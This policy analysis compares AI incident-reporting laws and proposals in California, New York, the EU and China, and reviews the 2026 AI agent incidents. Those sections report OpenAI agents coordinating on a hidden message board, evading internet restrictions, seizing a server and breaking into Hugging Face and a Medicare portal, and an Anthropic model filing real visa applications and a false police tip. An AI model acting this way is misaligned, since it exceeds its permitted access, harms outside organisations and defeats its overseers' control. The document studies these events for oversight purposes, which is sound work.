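Meanwhile, researchers were working out what information a reporting system should collect. In 2023 three leading developers promised the British government early access to their models. That week the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published Mulani and Whittlestone's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, which argued that access alone might not give officials enough warning. They drew on interviews with policy researchers, officials and company staff to propose a voluntary pilot.

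Each developer would send the government's Office for Artificial Intelligence a "training run report", ideally at least a month before training began. It would update the report during training, at least a month before release, and after release. One half of the report would cover capability tests: the model's intended uses, its benchmark scores, and every evaluation with its result, including tests of whether the model could carry out cyberattacks, design weapons or spread itself. The other half would cover computing: the number of operations, the hours of chip time, the number and type of chips, how they were networked, where they were and who provided them. Officials could use the computing figures to forecast how fast models would improve, and therefore how soon a policy had to be ready.

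Mulani and Whittlestone gave three reasons officials would need these reports even if they could use the model themselves: the government lacked the expertise to run some of the tests, using a model does not reveal facts such as how many chips trained it, and a report can arrive before the model is finished. They proposed a staff of one policy manager and two specialists, who would send recommendations to standards bodies, regulators and national security advisers. Three people could probably have read a few companies' reports but could hardly have checked them. Britain put its effort into an institute that tests models itself.

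*Responsible Reporting*, the 2024 paper by Kolt and colleagues, went into more detail about which information each group should receive. The work took place at Google DeepMind, so the plan came partly from a developer. The paper's appendices list individual questions. On cybersecurity, only the government would receive the locations of data centres and a list of known flaws in the software used for training, but the government, other developers and independent experts would all receive full reports of stolen weights. On biology, only the government would see a list of the biological data in the training set, but all three groups would learn whether the model could explain how to make a pandemic pathogen. The paper concedes that the categories overlap, since a new method for making a model behave safely may also be a commercial secret about how to build a better one.

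Kolt and colleagues described two ways to put this into practice. Under the voluntary approach, developers would pay a deposit when they joined and get it back in instalments as long as they took part in good faith. Reports that might damage a company's reputation could be shared with competitors without its name, though the government would know who had sent them. There are so few frontier developers that rivals could often guess which company it was. Under the regulatory approach, the law would create a safe harbour, fund government specialists, and penalise negligent or deliberate misreporting. Approved auditors could help detect false reports.

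Mulani and Whittlestone warned that compulsory or duplicate reporting may reduce the amount and quality of what companies share, since a company under a legal duty may send only what the law demands. Public evidence of sharing under the 2023 pledges exists for only two of 16 companies, which suggests that absent or vague duties are the bigger problem. Kolt and colleagues suggested that developers begin sharing voluntarily while lawmakers build parts of the scheme into regulation.

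McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, started from other industries. Companies that make or import more than a tonne of a chemical in the EU each year must register it and supply safety data, and American laboratories that handle certain dangerous substances must register and accept inspections. The paper proposed that each country keep a similar confidential register of frontier models. Before releasing a model, its developer would record:

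- its size, general design and main functions;
- the computing power, hardware and data used to train it;
- the security protecting it;
- the results of the developer's own tests;
- the plan for monitoring it after release.

Developers would confirm or update each entry twice a year, but would not need a licence or have to meet any safety standard. A developer that failed to register would face a fine set as a percentage of its annual turnover, but the main pressure would come from customers, who would have to check that a model was registered before using it. The rule would need little policing, because a developer has little reason to hide a product that no customer can lawfully use. The customer check would not cover models that developers keep for themselves. If models were registered only at release, officials would also learn about a dangerous one months later than under the GovAI pilot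 or the Commerce rule.

Several of these ideas have since become law. California's SB 53 uses the 10^26 threshold and requires quarterly summaries, but these cover risks from internal use rather than training plans. California and the EU both require incident reports, as Kolt and colleagues recommended, and the EU also requires technical documentation that resembles a registry entry. Neither adopted the deposit or required customers to check a register.

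### What companies now promise in writing

In 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI published frontier safety frameworks, which describe how a company will manage catastrophic risks. More companies did so after the Seoul summit of 2024. In these frameworks, companies could turn the loosely worded White House pledges into commitments that officials could rely on. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compared twelve frameworks in 2025, and one of its 65 criteria was how firmly each company promised to share information with governments and other developers.

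Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 scored highest, at 90 percent. Anthropic promised to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protections than the company's second level of safeguards, so officials know what would trigger a notice. It has since replaced its framework with a new version. G42 promised to give the government of the United Arab Emirates more detailed information than it would give industry partners. Amazon scored 75 percent for describing how it would exchange threat information with government agencies and other companies. Seven of the twelve companies scored 25 percent or less, mostly because they hedged or mentioned outsiders only as a source of advice. None of the twelve promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

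These scores measure the wording of company frameworks, which is a poor guide to conduct. OpenAI received 10 percent because its framework mentions working with government without specifying what it would share. Yet it was one of the two companies that Wang and colleagues credited with giving the government access. Amazon had earned nothing on the access indicator at the end of 2024.

The wording of a developer's framework matters more now that some laws refer to it. Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. Unless the law itself specifies what developers must report and when, such fines give them a reason to keep their promises vague. For example, a company that says it "may" notify a particular agency can hardly violate its framework by not doing so.

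## Laws that require AI developers to report to government

Laws in California, New York and the European Union now specify whom AI developers must report to and by when, which the 2023 pledges did not. Officials can fine a developer that fails to report. The laws differ most in which events a developer has to report.

### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Covered companies with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large frontier developers" and have extra duties. Reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the response to earthquakes and wildfires.

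Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The law recognises four kinds:

- someone accesses, alters or copies a model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

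A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police. The report to the Office of Emergency Services gives the incident's date, the reason it qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a "short and plain" description.

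Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months, unless the company proposes another reasonable schedule.

All these documents are exempt from California's public records law. The statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, lets the office and the attorney general share incident reports and whistleblowers' reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but does not list the quarterly summaries among the documents they may share. The public gets an annual report with anonymised totals. The first is due on January 1, 2027, according to *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the State of California's register of official reports.

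Only the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. These penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that hides an incident breaks the law without risking this fine.

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report to the attorney general or a federal authority if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The company may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to stop them, and a large developer must run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

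### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators make it less strict and closer to California's law, which they did in 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and large developers will also file confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

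The reports will go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the regulator that penalised Swedbank. The department already requires banks and insurers to report cyberattacks within 72 hours, and its staff are used to questioning companies about what they file. California's emergency office has no comparable experience supervising an industry. Neither agency started with specialists in frontier models, so their ability to assess the reports will depend largely on whom they hire.

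Illinois has passed a similar law, which its emergency management agency will administer, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary, describes a pending federal bill that would displace all three state laws.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the EU threshold or learning that it will. Article 55 requires the company to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission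 has published a template for these reports and does not treat filing one as an admission of wrongdoing.

Most of the detail is in a Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and Meta refused. By the time a signatory puts a model on the EU market, it must give the AI Office a model report. The report describes the model's design, abilities and uses, including any part it plays in developing other models. It also contains the results of the company's risk evaluations and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. The company may redact the report only where national security law requires it. It must normally update the report on its most capable models at least every six months.

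For incidents, the Code replaces "without undue delay" with fixed limits, which run from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

- 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

After the first report, the company must send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. California makes any follow-up optional.

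The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on August 2, 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The best-known test of the system so far is OpenAI's report to the AI Office that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes both this report and an earlier incident, in May, that OpenAI had not reported. The institute thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain why OpenAI reported only the July incident. The Act defines a serious incident as one that results in death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, or serious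 harm to property or the environment. Legislators wrote this definition for finished AI products and did not adapt it when they added rules for the underlying models. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, which would exclude most hacking. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they do not bind companies or courts.

### China's filing duty and how the regimes compare

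China relies mainly on filings made before launch. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the national internet regulator, if it offers the public a generative AI service that could sway opinion or mobilise people. In practice, officials review the file before the service opens. The file includes the sources of the training data, the keywords the service blocks and its answers to test questions, many about politically forbidden content. The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. Companies must also report illegal content they find and explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors on request. The measures exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so officials learn little through this system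 about models used only internally.

| | California | New York | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | August 2023 |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office | Cyberspace Administration |
| Main trigger | Training above 10^26 operations | Training above 10^26 operations | Training above 10^25 operations and sale in the EU | Public service that could sway opinion |
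| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code | Prompt report of illegal content |
| Internal models | Quarterly summary | Quarterly summary | Uncertain unless the model is on the EU market | Exempt |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million | Suspension of the service, besides penalties under other laws |

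### A theft of model weights

Suppose a large Californian developer discovers on day 0 that an intruder has copied the weights of its best released model, but nobody is hurt. The company sells the model in Europe and has signed the Code.

California's law, SB 53, does not require the company to report the theft. The first kind of critical safety incident covers stolen weights, but only if death or bodily injury results. The second and third kinds require catastrophic harm or an injury through loss of control, and the theft has caused neither. The fourth kind would apply only if the model had deceived its developer, for example by fooling the monitors and copying itself out. Read literally, the 24-hour rule covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents. The company could therefore have good reason to fear an attack with the stolen model and still have no duty under SB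 53 to warn anyone.

The quarterly summary would probably not mention the theft, since it covers risks from the company's own use of its models. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* explains that a developer's published safety framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights. If a company's security fell short of its framework, the attorney general could seek a fine, but someone, such as a member of the safety staff, would first have to report the lapse to the attorney general.

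If the thief used the model on day 40 to help make a poison that injured someone, the theft would become reportable. The 15 days would start when the developer discovered that the theft had led to an injury. If it learned this on day 60, California might not hear of the theft until day 75.

From January 2027 New York will have a much shorter reporting deadline, but the same gap in what developers must report. KPMG describes a definition shared by the three state laws, under which unauthorised access to model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. In the July 2025 versions of the California and New York bills, unauthorised access alone was enough to trigger a report, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

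Under the EU Code, the developer must report to the AI Office by day 5 and then send updates at least every four weeks while the case stays open. A company that had not signed the Code, such as Meta, would have a weaker duty. The Act's definition does not clearly cover a theft that leaves the original files intact, so the AI Office would have to rely on its guidelines and might have to defend them in court.

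Officials in Brussels could therefore learn of a theft in California before anyone in Sacramento does. The EU may share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it, so American officials could learn of the theft that way. Officials who learn of a theft early can still look for buyers and warn likely targets.

The reporting gap is wider if an intruder steals a model that the company has never released, which could be the model most worth stealing. The law may give no Western government a clear right to be told. The state laws still require an injury, and the AI Act may not apply at all, because it generally covers only models on the EU market. The Institute for Law & AI notes that some lawyers read the Act as applying from the start of development if a company intends to sell the model in Europe, but that reading would not cover a model meant only for staff.

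### What developers report about internal deployment

SB 53 and the EU Code both call for information about models in internal use, but Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies what a developer should report. Their April 2026 paper contains a draft list of questions covering abilities, uses, safeguards and internal rules. The questions apply to any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as research, evaluation or writing training data, even if customers can use the same model. Most earlier definitions of internal use covered only models that no outsider could use.

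Answering every question would be expensive, so they suggest starting with four:

- which worrying behaviours the company watches for in its models, and what it will do if it sees them;
- how the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones;
- what safeguards apply to internal models;
- what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how.

The four do not include the share of computing power that goes to internal models. That share is one of the riskier figures to publish, because competitors who saw it rise suddenly might put more of their own computing power into automated research to keep up.

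Publishing internal rules is also risky, because a company that learns of a competitor's weaker rules may use them to justify its own. Charnock and colleagues also admit that a developer could understate its risks if nobody outside can check its report. They think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, since false statements leave a written record. This seems optimistic for a company in a close race. They also mention a more convincing check, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR, the independent testing group, examine their most capable internal models for a joint risk report. In separate work, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

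Another weakness of SB 53 is that it requires a summary of "any assessment" of internal risk, so a company that assesses less has less to summarise. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would instead specify what companies must measure. In October 2026 it proposed making companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026). ARI had already published a detailed version in August, in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026).

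The August blueprint would have AI developers report on a schedule like that of companies listed on American stock markets, which file accounts every quarter and announce certain major events within four business days. Developers would file confidential quarterly reports on the automation of their research, and another report within four business days of discovering a material change. The duty would cover companies that have trained or begun training a model using at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

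The reports would rely on figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous work and the share of that work a human examines. Suppose a company's AI agents make 200,000 changes to its research code in one quarter, and staff examine 10,000 of them, or 5 percent. In the next quarter the agents make a million changes and staff again examine 10,000. The company could truthfully write that it had maintained its human review, but the rate would have fallen to 1 percent. The blueprint also covers whether supervisors have enough time and information to judge the work, and whether they can stop it before it feeds into other research.

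ARI would penalise knowingly false statements and missing records, but would protect companies that correct honest mistakes and would never penalise a company solely for a truthful disclosure. This last protection addresses some of the fear that keeps companies from looking for problems, but it is weaker than a safe harbour because a company could still be liable for the conduct it disclosed. Only the category on safety, evaluation and oversight would have a public summary.

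A "material change" would be difficult to define. Charnock and colleagues want a new report every 90 days or after any significant change, but they concede that such triggers depend on companies to monitor themselves. Frequent changes could also lead to rushed reports. The fixed quarterly report at least limits how long a company can delay reporting a change.

### The case for incident reports and the complaint about paperwork

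California's lawmakers had expert advice when they wrote SB 53. Newsom had vetoed a stricter AI safety bill in September 2024 and asked three academics to lead a study of what the state should do instead. In the resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended "adverse event reporting", a term from medicine for collecting cases in which a product has done harm. They argued that no safety policy can prevent every serious harm, so governments also need to learn what happens once people are using a model. Reports of harm could show that an agency already has the power to deal with a problem, or that no agency does and the law needs to change.

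Officials do not have to predict the right dangers in advance for this argument to hold, but they do have to hear about events before the damage is large, which California's definition largely prevents. The report's recommendation also concerned harm after release, while much of the danger now comes from models inside the company. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses a wider definition that includes events that "could have caused harm", which would easily cover a theft of model weights in which nobody is hurt.

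Industry groups object that the reports will create work without improving safety. In Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025), Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association calls SB 53's reporting mandates vague and "untethered to measurable standards". An analysis for the California State Assembly partly supports him, acknowledging that the bill set no particular standards for developers' published disclosures. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raises a similar problem with a proposed federal framework, which also uses the phrase "critical safety incident". It warns that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, the definition of a reportable incident was still not settled.

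Overlapping laws add to developers' reporting work. From 2027, a large developer will have to send California and New York a total of eight summaries of internal risk a year. If one of its models helped cause a deadly cyberattack, the developer might have to alert the police within 24 hours, New York within 72 hours, the AI Office within 5 days and California within 15 days, each under a different law. The engineers needed for these reports would also be trying to stop the attack. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists further bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

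Even so, this is a small burden for companies that spend billions of dollars on computing. Ten developers each filing eight summaries a year would produce 80, a tiny fraction of the number of suspicious activity reports that banks file. A common form would remove much of the duplication. SB 53 already lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule, and OpenAI has called for common global standards. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

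The complaint is more persuasive about what the reports contain. California may receive only a few sentences about an incident, and it cannot use SB 53 to demand an investigation or a second report. It also cannot clearly warn other developers that the same failure could happen to them. A company can meet its deadline with a report that may not help anyone prevent the next incident.

California is already reconsidering its law. After several incidents with AI agents, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies in September 2026 to draft new safety rules, some from the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). A November announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), recommends wider incident reporting, independent testing and more openness about automated AI research.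 Lawmakers have drafted bills based on these recommendations, according to *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026). The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised "full incident reporting".

The Institute for Law & AI suggests rewriting the definition so that companies would have to report certain events when they happen, whether or not anyone is hurt: theft of unreleased weights, an autonomous cyberattack by a model, damage to critical infrastructure and a model's circumvention of its developer's controls. A company can observe these events, so it would not have to estimate whether catastrophic risk had "materially increased". The institute also proposes that companies report near misses and preserve evidence for five years, and that the Office of Emergency Services be able to compel testimony, examine the systems involved and send confidential alerts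 to other developers.

The proposal would close the gap in the stolen-weights example if it also covered released models whose weights are secret. But its rule on circumvented controls could lead to over-reporting, as happened with banks. If a developer's agents carried out a million tasks a day and worked around a restriction in one of every 10,000, that company would have to report 36,500 incidents a year, most of them trivial. Reports of stolen weights will always be rare enough for officials to read each one. For circumvented controls, California could require immediate reports only when an agent reaches an outside system or disables monitoring, and have companies count the minor cases in their quarterly summaries.

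## How long governments waited to hear of the 2026 AI agent incidents

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their AI agents had got into other organisations' systems, mostly during tests that should have kept them contained. Agents are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some of the affected organisations were public bodies, and published dates show roughly how long they waited to hear about it.

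| Incident | When it happened | When the developer noticed | When the victim heard | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 19 | July 20 | July 21 |
| An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal | June | By September | September | By September 30 |
| An Anthropic model filed 20 US visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | October 8 | October 9 |
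| An Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip | July | Late September | Early October | October 9 |

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. They were looking for material that would help them complete the test. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister said the breach of Medicare, the country's public health insurer, had minor direct effects but was "completely unacceptable".

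Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted visa applications there. The department processed none of the applications.

### Noticing an incident and reporting it

A victim may wait a long time to hear of an incident because the developer doesn't know about it, or because the developer knows but hasn't disclosed it. A legal reporting deadline can shorten only the second delay.

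OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, six days after the Hugging Face break-in ended. It connected the two the next day, told Hugging Face, and made the incident public the day after that. Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion itself and announced it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that Hugging Face knew an AI agent was responsible but not which model powered it. Only OpenAI could have identified the model, and it did not make the connection until four days after Hugging Face's announcement.

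Some of its staff had seen warning signs much earlier. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives this sequence:

- Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents left each other notes, and saw agents reaching the internet against the rules.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to agents in a hacking test and advised that the test could continue.
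- On July 5, after another alarm, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software server. They took it offline and tightened the rules.
- On July 7, the hacking tests resumed. Agents reached the internet again the next day.

The June alarm came two weeks before the break-in. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board at the time. METR, which investigated independently, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated there and about 700 had joined the attack. When OpenAI noticed the incident therefore depends on whose knowledge counts. Staff knew in May that agents were getting around their restrictions, but nobody with the authority to stop the tests put the evidence together until July 19.

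Other victims may have waited longer than Hugging Face. In an update on July 28, OpenAI (2026) said that its agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the attack, and that it was still notifying the services' owners.

Anthropic took far longer to notice its incidents. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, report that the company discovered them in late September and told the State Department on October 8. The department therefore heard about the application from May at least four months later, but only one to two and a half weeks after Anthropic knew. The Philadelphia police complained that detecting and reporting the false tip took about two months. Most of that time also passed before Anthropic knew about the tip.

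Anthropic found several incidents from different months at about the same time, which suggests that it was searching old records. It called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

The Medicare breach is harder to judge because it is unclear when OpenAI discovered it. OpenAI may have found the breach in June and said nothing for about three months, or its monitoring may have missed the breach until September. The Australian government has reason to object in either case, but OpenAI would have withheld information only in the first.

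The victims also had little time to prepare for the news. Hugging Face and the State Department each heard one day before the public. OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about their cryptography findings well before the public, but they had more reason for caution with those findings. Publishing the weaknesses could have helped attackers, whereas the agents' activity had already stopped.

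### Which reporting duties applied

No AI law clearly required the developers to tell any of these victims. Under California's SB 53 and the EU's rules, developers report to a government office, so a developer could meet every deadline without contacting the organisation whose computers its agents had entered. Other laws may require notice to victims, for example when someone steals personal data, but none of these four cases clearly fell under such a law.

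SB 53 probably did not cover the Hugging Face break-in. There were no reported injuries, and any damage was far below $1 billion, so the only category that might fit is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The agents did get around controls, but that does not always involve deception, and the law excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI had designed this test to provoke hacking, though not against outsiders, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether the exclusion applies. If the law did apply, the report was due by August 3, almost two weeks after OpenAI told the public.

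The EU duty was stronger, and OpenAI did report the break-in to the AI Office. The Code of Practice's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches would have made the report due by July 25. But OpenAI attributes most of the attack to a research prototype it never intended to release, which may put that model outside the AI Act. GPT-5.6 Sol, a less capable model, was also involved. If OpenAI was selling it in Europe by then, it is much easier to argue that the company had a duty to report.

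The visa applications and the false tip almost certainly fell outside both regimes. Nobody was hurt, and the State Department said nobody had hacked or compromised its systems. The Medicare breach might count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, but a report to European officials would not have reached the Australian government unless those officials passed it on.

### OpenAI's published list and California's lawsuit

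In September 2026 OpenAI began publishing reports of incidents in which its models had acted against its intentions. According to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), the company had published 19 cases by October 16, most of them from May or June. Readers therefore learned of a typical case three to five months after it happened. Other developers can use the list to look for the same failures in their own systems, but the delay makes it less useful as a warning. Because publication is voluntary, readers also cannot tell how many cases, if any, the company left out.

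On November 16, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The central allegation is that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). This allegation concerns how OpenAI ran its tests, so the suit could succeed even if the company reported everything on time.

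OpenAI's disclosures could still matter in court because they include some of the evidence the state would want to show that the attack was foreseeable. In its technical report, OpenAI describes the June alarm and the decision to continue, and concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with that history on the day the report came out.

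Hoefer points out that the details that make a candid report useful to other developers, such as what engineers knew and when, can be just as useful to a plaintiff. A company that expects a lawsuit may still investigate thoroughly but publish much less.

### The White House accord

Members of Congress demanded urgent action after the July attack, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*. The White House chose a voluntary agreement. On September 29 President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of checks that it asks of companies:

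1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including unintended access to other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also assesses the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure that staff fix the problems.

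The accord does not require a company to report anything to the government or to a victim. If OpenAI had followed it in June, the alarm could have gone from the on-call staff to the checking team and then to the board committee. That might have stopped the tests before the break-in, because the information existed but the people responsible for incident response did not understand it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the attacks. A board committee would help in such a case only if it was willing to overrule the executives.

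Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" and called the accord morally binding. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start". Like the 2023 White House pledges, the accord has no legal force, though according to its text, lawmakers may eventually turn the measures into laws or regulations. Its four layers are fairly specific, but unlike the pledges, they do not mention sharing information with governments.

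### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump named four officials to lead the Super Intelligence Force: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices; Scott Kupor of the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary for research. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the group answers to the president and his chief of staff. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) notes that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps organisations defend their networks, had no visible part in the group.

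Anthropic told the Force about its incidents on October 9, five days after the announcement. Its leaders replied the same day with a public statement to the whole industry. They told companies to "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and said they would not tolerate delayed notification. They also told Anthropic to help anyone it had harmed and to be open with the public and the affected organisations, which state and European laws do not require companies to notify.

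The statement called all this "not optional", but it cited no statute and set no deadline or penalty. It referred to the accord, which contains no duty to report. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) says that the Force is trying to use existing law to make companies behave responsibly. The FTC could perhaps act against a company that misled the public about an incident, but it is much less clear that existing law requires a company to report one unprompted. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that experts doubt that US law applies at all to agents that act on their own.

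The Force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting on October 15. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), this started a 120-day window, ending February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. The president's science advisers will report on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and control and accountability for models. Stan writes that Michael was assigned to build a system to warn the government early of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems at AI companies. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

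### A federal definition of a control incident

The day after that meeting, CISA, the NSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of agents. The agencies define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. A near miss is an event that creates a foreseeable risk of a control incident. Companies can report both to the three agencies.

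The definition fits the 2026 incidents much better than California's does. It requires no injury and applies even if nobody outside the company is affected. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look like a control incident, since nobody hacked the model or told it to use the real website. If an attacker had tricked the model into using it, the case would fall outside the definition and be closer to an ordinary cyberattack.

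OpenAI's warning signs from May and June would probably have qualified too, at least as near misses. If the practices had existed and OpenAI had followed them, officials could have received a report two weeks or more before the break-in. They might not have seen the danger, since OpenAI's own responders, who knew the system far better, thought the test could continue. The practices also call for a company to preserve evidence, find the root cause and strengthen its controls before systems resume operation, and these steps might have helped more than a report. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests two days after finding that agents had taken over a server, and the attack followed within a week.

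The practices are advisory, and companies face no penalty for ignoring them. Companies also have much discretion over which events count as "significant". Some discretion is necessary, because otherwise officials would receive a report each time an agent ignored a minor instruction. The agencies could make the judgement easier by publishing examples of events that do and don't count.

### From threats to lighter liability

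By November the Force had changed its approach. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a company blog post that relies on one unnamed official, describes a closed meeting on November 12. Officials there urged federal agencies to limit, for at least 12 months, the regulatory liability of companies that report serious incidents. They argued that the usual standards for taking action might be outdated and discourage companies from sharing information. Michael was still working with the companies on standard reporting procedures, so the early-warning system was not yet finished.

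A White House memo dated December 7 extended the idea to industry in general. According to Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*, agencies are to spend the next year encouraging voluntary reports of cyber threats, including incidents that no law requires companies to disclose. Agencies are also to examine their rules and propose ways to reduce the liability that reporting can create. A company would still have to fix the weaknesses it reported. Geller (2026), in *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*, attributes the move to concern that the government knows too little about growing threats.

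Threats and leniency may both fail to get companies to report incidents. Suppose a company finds an incident that outsiders have a 10 percent chance of uncovering, and that hiding it would cost the company $50 million if they did. The expected cost of staying silent is then $5 million. If reporting the incident would lead to $20 million in penalties and lawsuits, a company that cared only about money would stay silent.

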